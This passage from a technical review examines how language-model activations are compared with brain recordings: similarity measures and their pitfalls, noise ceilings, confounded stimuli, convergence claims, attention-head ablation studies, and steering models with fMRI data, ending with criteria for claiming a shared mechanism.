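Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 percent on six-step problems and from 67.7 to 75.4 percent on seven-step problems, with almost no change on shorter ones. These percentages are consistent with samples of 171 and 65 problems, which would mean 13 and 5 more correct answers. The seven-step gain is too small to rule out chance on its own.

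The target came from the final layer. If Sun and colleagues also made the change there, as their description suggests, no later layer processed the altered vector and no later token could attend to it, so the change could affect the rest of the solution only by changing the next token. A different token might start another step or rephrase the work, which could help even if the trajectory plays no part in the reasoning. They report no comparison with equally large movements in random directions or towards the average of incorrect solutions, so the gain can't yet be attributed to the ideal path.

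A second experiment used the classifier to decide when to intervene. Adding another "Step" heading to the solutions it flagged corrected 26 wrong answers and made 14 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 0.9 percentage points. Adding "Wait, let me double check" to every solution lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, and restricting it to flagged solutions reduced the loss to 0.7 points. The classifier therefore helps mostly by avoiding harm to solutions that were already right.

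The clearest causal result is that a direction in activation space influences when the model stops reasoning. Sun and colleagues computed the average direction from activations at the reasoning steps to activations at the end of the reasoning. Pushing activations along this direction shortened the solutions, and pushing them the opposite way lengthened them. Moderate pushes changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, but strong pushes made the model repeat itself.

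## Comparing artificial and biological representations

Researchers compare a language model with a brain by comparing their responses to the same stimuli and summarizing the result as an alignment score. They can't compare the two number by number because no entry in the model's activation vector corresponds to a particular neuron. Many papers treat a high score as a sign that model and brain compute something in common. Several studies from 2026 test that interpretation by changing the model.

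### Four measures of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works in three steps:

1. Present the same conditions to both systems and record their activation vectors.
2. Within each system, measure how far apart the vectors are for every pair of conditions. The results form a representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Correlate the entries of the two matrices, usually by rank.

*Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) used 118 images, which make 6,903 pairs. It built one matrix for each brain region from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen; one for each millisecond of magnetic recordings; and one for each layer of an image-recognition network. The matrices all have the same format, so one can compare any two.

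Three other measures are common:

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products instead of distances. After subtracting each system's mean activation, let *K* and *L* be the tables of dot products between conditions. CKA is Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²), the cosine between the two tables.
- Procrustes distance treats each set of vectors as a shape. One centres both shapes, scales them to the same size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the distance that remains.
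- Regression predicts the response of each neuron or voxel (a small cube of tissue in an fMRI scan) as a weighted sum of the model's units. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses.

If RSA uses straight-line distances, rotating all the activity in one system changes none of the four scores. Comparing the ranks of distances also discards their sizes. The plain regression score stays the same under any invertible linear change to the model's activity, including the shear that altered angles inside an attention head. It is also unaffected by anything the model represents that the brain does not.

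For a small example, suppose a brain has the reusable code from the first table of coordinates, with stimuli A and B in contexts 1 and 2. Model 1 has the separate codes from that table. Model 2 represents only the stimulus, so its vector is (0, 0, 0) for A and (3, 0, 0) for B in either context. The distances are:

| Pair of conditions | Brain | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
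| A1 and B1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A1 and B2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 |
| A2 and B1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 |
| A2 and B2 | 3 | 4.1 | 3 |
| B1 and B2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The rank correlation with the brain is 0.74 for Model 1 and 0.87 for Model 2. Model 2 gets the higher score even though it has no information about context and couldn't do the reversal task. The stimulus accounts for most of the distance in the brain's code, and Model 2 reproduces that part. The other measures give different answers:

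| Comparison with the brain | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| CKA | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Variance in the brain that regression predicts | 100% | 69% |

Regression gives Model 1 a perfect score, even though a context decoder trained on A transfers to B in the brain but not in Model 1. None of the four numbers measures whether context directions are parallel, so researchers interested in abstraction have to test for parallelism separately in each system.

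Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, report that regression and RSA generally agree about which kinds of network best match visual, auditory and entorhinal areas. But the two methods could agree on this ranking even if every network in it represented information in a different format from the brain.

### Noise and confounded stimuli

Brain recordings vary from trial to trial, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1 with them. The noise ceiling estimates the highest correlation the data allow. If repeated measurements of the same responses correlate at 0.25, a perfect, noiseless model would reach about √0.25 = 0.5. Researchers divide the model's measured correlation by this ceiling, so 0.4 becomes 0.8.

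Researchers test a regression, as they do a decoder, on stimuli left out of the fitting. But this test is not enough if the held-out stimuli share an obvious feature with the training stimuli. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, had this problem with fMRI recordings of ten adults who judged 70 conclusions as true or false. Some problems were syllogisms about invented words ("All blons are pink"). The others were chains of comparisons, such as who is slower than whom.

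Ten open-weight language models judged the same problems, which were either syllogisms or comparisons. In brain regions associated with deductive reasoning, the models' average score was about 76 percent of the ceiling across all problems, but only about 27 percent within either type. A model feature that only separates syllogisms from comparisons can predict any voxel that responds more to one of them. Xiao and colleagues say that this separation largely accounts for the higher score. Untrained models also scored above zero across all problems and close to zero within each type. The study may have widened the separation by giving the models different instructions for each type and by estimating the brain responses to each type in a separate analysis.

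Both percentages also overstate the variance explained. Xiao and colleagues describe them as shares of explainable variance, but compute them as one correlation divided by another. With a ceiling of 0.257, the 76 percent corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.20, and the 27 percent to about 0.08. Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so the shares would be roughly 58 and 7 percent. The models still predicted the responses within each type better than untrained models did, so some alignment remains to be explained.

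Shared inputs can raise similarity scores even between untrained networks. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared two image networks with random weights and found a CKA of 0.99. Similar images produce similar activity in almost any network, so the tables of dot products that CKA compares match. After a correction for the similarity of the images, the random pair scored 0.43, while a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version scored 0.72. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes another experiment in which RSA scores between models depended on the location of pixels that leaked information about the images.

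The reverse error is also possible. When Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare many pairs of networks, the similarity scores did not cleanly reflect which networks had learned the same tasks, because easy features dominated the distances.

The choice of brain region also matters. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the brain's language network from the multiple-demand network, which is active during mathematics and unfamiliar problems. It cites a study in which language models' alignment with the language network during training mainly tracked their grasp of formal linguistic rules and, less closely, their reasoning. Close alignment with the language network is therefore weak evidence about how a model draws inferences.

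### From a high score to a shared process

The usual argument from alignment is that if a model and a brain share a process, their activity will be similar, and since their activity is similar, they must share a process. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because other things can also make activity similar. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) names Guest and Martin (2023) and Bowers and colleagues (2023) among those who have challenged the inference on logical or empirical grounds. Dujmović and colleagues (2024) argue against representational similarity analysis (RSA) in particular.

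It is also a mistake to infer that the brain lacks a representation because a model can reproduce brain activity without it. When people hear four-word sentences at four words a second, their brain activity has rhythms at 1, 2 and 4 cycles a second, the rates of the sentences, phrases and words. Frank and Yang reproduced this pattern from vectors that represent single words and contain no sentence structure. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* warns against concluding that the brain doesn't represent sentences. Frank and Yang's result shows only that the pattern can arise without sentence structure.

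A high alignment score can be evidence that a model shares the brain's process without proving it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often systems with different processes score as high. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of sharing the brain's process before testing, and models that do share it pass some threshold 90 percent of the time. A pass raises the chance to only 24 percent if models with other processes pass 70 percent of the time, but to 82 percent if they pass 5 percent of the time. The two random image networks suggest that some measures are closer to the first case.

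Feather and colleagues accept that data can rule out models but can never establish that a model *is* the natural process. They therefore recommend testing the remaining models with more stimuli and more measures. They also propose a fixed standard for passing a test, under which a model should differ from a brain no more than brains differ from each other. To apply it, researchers choose a measure and use it to calculate the distances between every pair of brains and between the model and each brain. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances from the brains aren't systematically larger.

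Models can look much better by this standard than when compared with the noise ceiling. If a model reaches 0.63 of the noise ceiling for an animal, and another animal's brain reaches 0.70, the model does 90 percent as well as the second brain. Feather and colleagues report figures of about 90 percent for some recordings from visual areas in monkeys, mice and people. In the monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models fall far below the level set by other animals. Models have thus come closest to brains in sensory areas, and the evidence for higher cognition is weaker.

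If models pass a test when no difference appears, little data makes it easy to pass. With three animals, there are three distances between brains and three from the model to a brain. Even if all three model distances were larger than those between brains, a two-sided rank test would give a *p*-value of 0.1, so only the second condition could fail the model. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be lenient when data are limited, and recommend checking how the similarity between animals changes as neurons and stimuli are added.

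Passing the test proposed by Feather and colleagues would not establish that a model and a brain use the same process. They say the test assesses similarity at the level of the algorithm, but one geometry can be compatible with several algorithms, as the circles in modular addition showed. The test can't yet be applied to the hippocampal context code because no single patient's recordings included enough neurons to form a brain-to-brain baseline.

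### Do representations converge?

Models and brains may resemble each other because there is only one good way to represent the world. Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, whatever their architecture, training data or modality (such as text or images). Huh and colleagues' evidence was that alignment between models increased with capability.

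Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that model size inflates such scores. One can see why with CKA. If two networks of width *d* respond to *n* inputs with unrelated random noise, their expected CKA is about

*d* / (*n* + *d*).

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks get a similarity score of 0.33 if they are 500 units wide and 0.80 if they are 4,000 units wide. Depth also raises the score when researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers, because deeper networks have more pairs.

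Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores by shuffling which input goes with which activation vector and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. After the correction, CKA and Procrustes similarity largely stopped growing with model size. A measure of shared neighbours, which counts how many of the inputs closest to a given input are the same in both models, still grew. As models grew, they became more similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

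The dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the growth in CKA, so global convergence may still be real. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs, which Shi and colleagues attribute at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 percent of 1,000 images but the closest 0.01 percent of 100,000, so the larger test requires agreement on much finer distinctions.

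Even complete agreement about nearest neighbours would provide little evidence about abstract geometry. In the worked example, the nearest neighbour of each condition is the same stimulus in the other context, in the brain and in both models. The three systems therefore agree perfectly on this measure, yet one has a reusable context code, one has separate codes and one has no context code. Convergence between artificial networks also does not show that they converge with brains. Feather and colleagues note that the best code depends on the constraints a system operates under, and that biological constraints are quite different.

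### Removing the heads that resemble a brain

Models that perform better often match brain activity better. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 open models with fMRI recordings and found that instruction tuning improved both task performance and brain alignment. *fMRI-LM* (2025) cites earlier work in which alignment correlated strongly with performance and preceded gains in capability during training. But a correlation across models doesn't show that the brain-like parts of a model are responsible for its performance.

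Pinier and colleagues gave seventeen language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a text version of a pattern-completion task that people had already done. The people had seen seven icons in one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, and chosen the missing eighth icon, in this case B. The models saw words in place of icons, after three solved examples, and had to answer immediately. Their scores ranged from 25.0 to 87.5 percent correct.

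The human data were EEG recordings, which measure voltage at the scalp. The researchers took the 600 milliseconds after each time a participant's gaze landed on an icon and averaged the signal over 17 frontal electrodes and over participants. This gave one waveform per pattern and an 8-by-8 dissimilarity matrix. Every attention head in every model then received three scores:

- The brain score is the rank correlation between the head's own 8-by-8 matrix and the human one.
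- The patching score estimates how much the head's normal output would raise the probability of the right answer in a prompt whose pattern has been scrambled. Heads with high scores are called function-vector heads.
- The concept score measures how consistently the head's output groups items by pattern, whether they use English words, German words or symbols, and whether or not the prompt lists possible answers.

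Brain scores barely correlated with patching scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. The correlation between brain scores and concept scores averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

Pinier and colleagues then zeroed the outputs of progressively more heads, starting with the highest-ranked, and compared the accuracy with the accuracy after removing the same number of random heads. Two of the rankings were based on attention patterns that had stood out among the most brain-aligned heads of Llama-3.1-70B. In one, repetition heads attend to repeated elements, and in the other, novelty heads attend to the element that occurs once.

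| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss compared with random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain-aligned | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty | never above 0.3 points | – |

The gap between the first and third rows is partly a result of the method, because the patching score selects heads by their estimated effect on the answer to the same task. Random removal is a fairer comparison for the brain score. Over the first 30 percent of heads, removing brain-aligned heads did more damage than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models. Brain alignment therefore gave some information about which heads matter, but not much.

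The attention of the novelty heads correlated positively with where people looked in all 17 models (0.373 on average), yet removing these heads usually did *less* damage than removing random heads. This is possible because a random selection includes some of the crucial heads, while the novelty ranking apparently tends to select heads the task doesn't require. The match with human gaze may not reflect novelty, because in five of the eight patterns the element that occurs once is also the answer. The average correlation was 0.47 on those five patterns and 0.12 on the other three.

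Removing repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B made the model worse at the task but left its measured representation of the pattern intact. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 of these heads, accuracy fell from 70.5 to 65.0 percent. A classifier reading the later concept heads still identified the pattern on every trial, and the consistency of those heads' geometry across answer formats rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427. Examining only the concept heads would therefore not have shown why the model made more errors.

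### How far the EEG result reaches

The human matrix has only 28 distinct entries. If they were independent, the rank correlation for a head with no relation to the brain would have a standard deviation of 0.19. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, so about 24 would score above 0.5 by chance. The entries are not independent, since each pattern contributes to seven of them, so chance correlations probably vary more than this. A noisy ranking would correlate weakly with anything, including causal importance. Recomputing the scores separately for two halves of the participants would show how much of the ranking is stable.

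The 20 most brain-aligned heads don't seem very distinctive. In the average model, novelty heads made up 44.4 percent of them, compared with 46.7 percent of all heads. Repetition heads were only modestly overrepresented, at 22.6 percent compared with 17.5 percent.

The target may also have little to do with inference. Pinier and colleagues say that their signal can reflect visual inspection, attention and difficulty as well as reasoning, and it is averaged over participants who contributed different amounts of data. The analysis might identify different heads with other electrodes, time windows or recording methods.

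Setting a head's output to zero has the drawbacks described earlier for zeroing a context coordinate, and backup heads could hide the importance of the removed heads. The random sets also weren't matched by layer, so some of the differences could come from which layers the heads are in. These problems affect the size of the losses more than their order, which was the same in every model for the function-vector, concept and brain rankings.

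### Steering a model with brain recordings

Xiao and colleagues used brain data in a different way, to change what a model does. Their procedure starts from a problem that the model got wrong and a particular person got right:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the person's voxels from the model's activations at a given layer.
2. Find the direction in activation space that makes the predicted brain response more similar to the person's recorded response.
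3. Move the activations that way in small steps, up to a limit. Check the model's answer every five steps, and stop as soon as it is correct.
4. Repeat with the recordings of each of the ten people, and count the problem as solved if any of them works.

In six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this procedure corrected every wrong answer. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the only possible answers were "True" and "False", so any change that flipped the answer corrected it, and the procedure used the right answer to decide when to stop. Success with a single person's recordings ranged from 52 to 86 percent. Ten independent attempts with a 52 percent success rate would succeed at least once 99.9 percent of the time. When Xiao and colleagues applied a similar procedure to problems the models had answered correctly, it changed up to 37.6 percent of the answers to wrong ones.

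The controls are better evidence. When random numbers replaced the fMRI data, the same search corrected fewer answers, especially when the limit on movement was small. Signals from reasoning regions also worked better than signals from language regions. The recordings therefore seem to add something that the model's own activity lacks.

A harder test applied one fixed direction, the average of the successful shifts, to new problems. Accuracy improved in four of the six models, and random directions didn't help. But a shift counted as successful only if it led to the right answer, so the average contains information about right answers. Two thirds of the original problems had true conclusions. If a model's errors were mostly "False" answers to these problems, the average shift would push the model towards "True", which could raise accuracy by correcting a bias without improving reasoning.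 Reporting the gains separately for true and false conclusions would help show whether this happened.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on the correct answers, with or without an added objective derived from the recordings. The added objective improved performance by 2.2 percentage points on average, with a range from 0.5 to 6.4. The 13-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the best of five runs under each method, for one model on one type of problem. Using random data instead of the recordings gave a smaller benefit, and using codes for the correct answers did no better than random data. This last result is evidence against the idea that the recordings helped only by conveying the correct answers.

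After fine-tuning, the models reasoned better, but their scores on the standard measure of brain alignment did not consistently rise. The method was not designed to raise these scores. Its best version leaves the constant term out of the regression, which adds a systematic shift to the direction, so the activations don't simply move towards the human response. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, similarly uses brain recordings as a coordinate system for steering a model, not as a target for it to match.

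### People and models that make the same mistakes

A third study compared the behaviour of models and people and recorded no brain activity. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems. In one, coffee is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and respondents choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79 percent of people chose "colder". When the problem said "stew" instead of "coffee", fewer than 1 percent did.

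Models were sensitive to the same kinds of detail as people. Gemma 4 12B fitted the human data best, with a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across problem types. The strongest models, including GPT-5.2, were more accurate than people and resembled them less, because they avoided many human errors.

To find out why the models' answers resembled people's, Studdiford and Lupyan sorted attention heads by activation patching. Content-sensitive heads changed the output when an irrelevant word changed, such as "painting" to "mountain". Abstraction-sensitive heads changed it when a relation changed, such as "north of" to "south of". Setting content-sensitive heads to zero reduced the match with people much more than zeroing random heads did, while zeroing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than zeroing random heads. They conclude that models contain abstract representations, but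 that their answers are human-like because of pattern matching on content.

The title refers to "shared mechanisms", but the study observed a mechanism only in the models. People could make the same errors for other reasons, such as assuming that a story wouldn't mention a stove unless it mattered. The ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of content sensitivity. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can spread through more of the network, and removing them also lowered the models' accuracy more. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show whether a head's sensitivity to content matters apart from its position.

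If the conclusion holds, it complicates the idea that abstract codes make models reason like people. But it doesn't apply directly to the reversal task, because the words in that task are meaningless.

### Whether the results conflict

Pinier and colleagues found that resemblance to a brain is a poor guide to which heads a model relies on, while Xiao and colleagues improved models by steering them with brain data. Both findings can be true because the methods test different things. Ranking heads by alignment tests whether the model normally uses what it shares with the brain, whereas steering tests whether a direction derived from a brain *can* change the answer, perhaps through a dormant pathway. The studies also used different types of recording and different tasks, and Pinier and colleagues changed single heads while Xiao and colleagues changed the combined attention output of whole layers.

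Merlin and Toneva (2026) pose the more direct challenge to Pinier and colleagues. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, they trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling language well. These models did substantially worse than matched brain-aligned models on over 200 tasks. But this training is a fat-handed intervention, like the geometric training in the reversal study. Making a model worse at predicting a brain's response to text may require removing information about the text that both the model and the brain need, whatever process each applies to it. Pinier and colleagues add that altering a model through training tests a different claim from ranking its heads on one task.

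Showing a real conflict would require the same units and the same data. One could rank the directions in Xiao and colleagues' models by how well they predict fMRI responses within one type of problem, then remove the normal variation along the most predictive ones. If the models stayed as accurate without that variation, but steering along those directions still corrected errors, then brain-derived steering would be using directions the models don't ordinarily use.

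### What a claim of shared mechanism requires

A claim that a model and a brain share a mechanism needs evidence about both systems, and an alignment score supplies only part of it. For the reversal task, the claim should meet these standards:

1. The model predicts brain activity for words and blocks left out of the fitting, within each stimulus and response, and does so better than an untrained network of the same size.
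2. Its distance from each brain is no greater than the distance between brains, with enough neurons per person to detect a difference.
3. Models known to work differently score lower. A network that relearns each word separately is the obvious rival.
4. Changing the aligned direction in the model changes its answers as the proposed mechanism predicts, while equally large changes in other directions do not.
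5. A matching change in the brain has the matching effect. If shifting the context coordinate makes the model apply the other rule to all four words, shifting hippocampal activity along its context direction should do the same to an animal's choices.
6. The two systems go through corresponding steps. After a single error, the context coordinate should move before the next word appears in both, or else the claim should be limited to the format in which they store the result.

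Xiao and colleagues compared their models with untrained ones, and Pinier and colleagues intervened on brain-aligned heads, but neither study changed activity in a brain. The fifth standard, the hardest to meet, is the one that would distinguish a shared mechanism from two systems that only look alike under the same stimuli.
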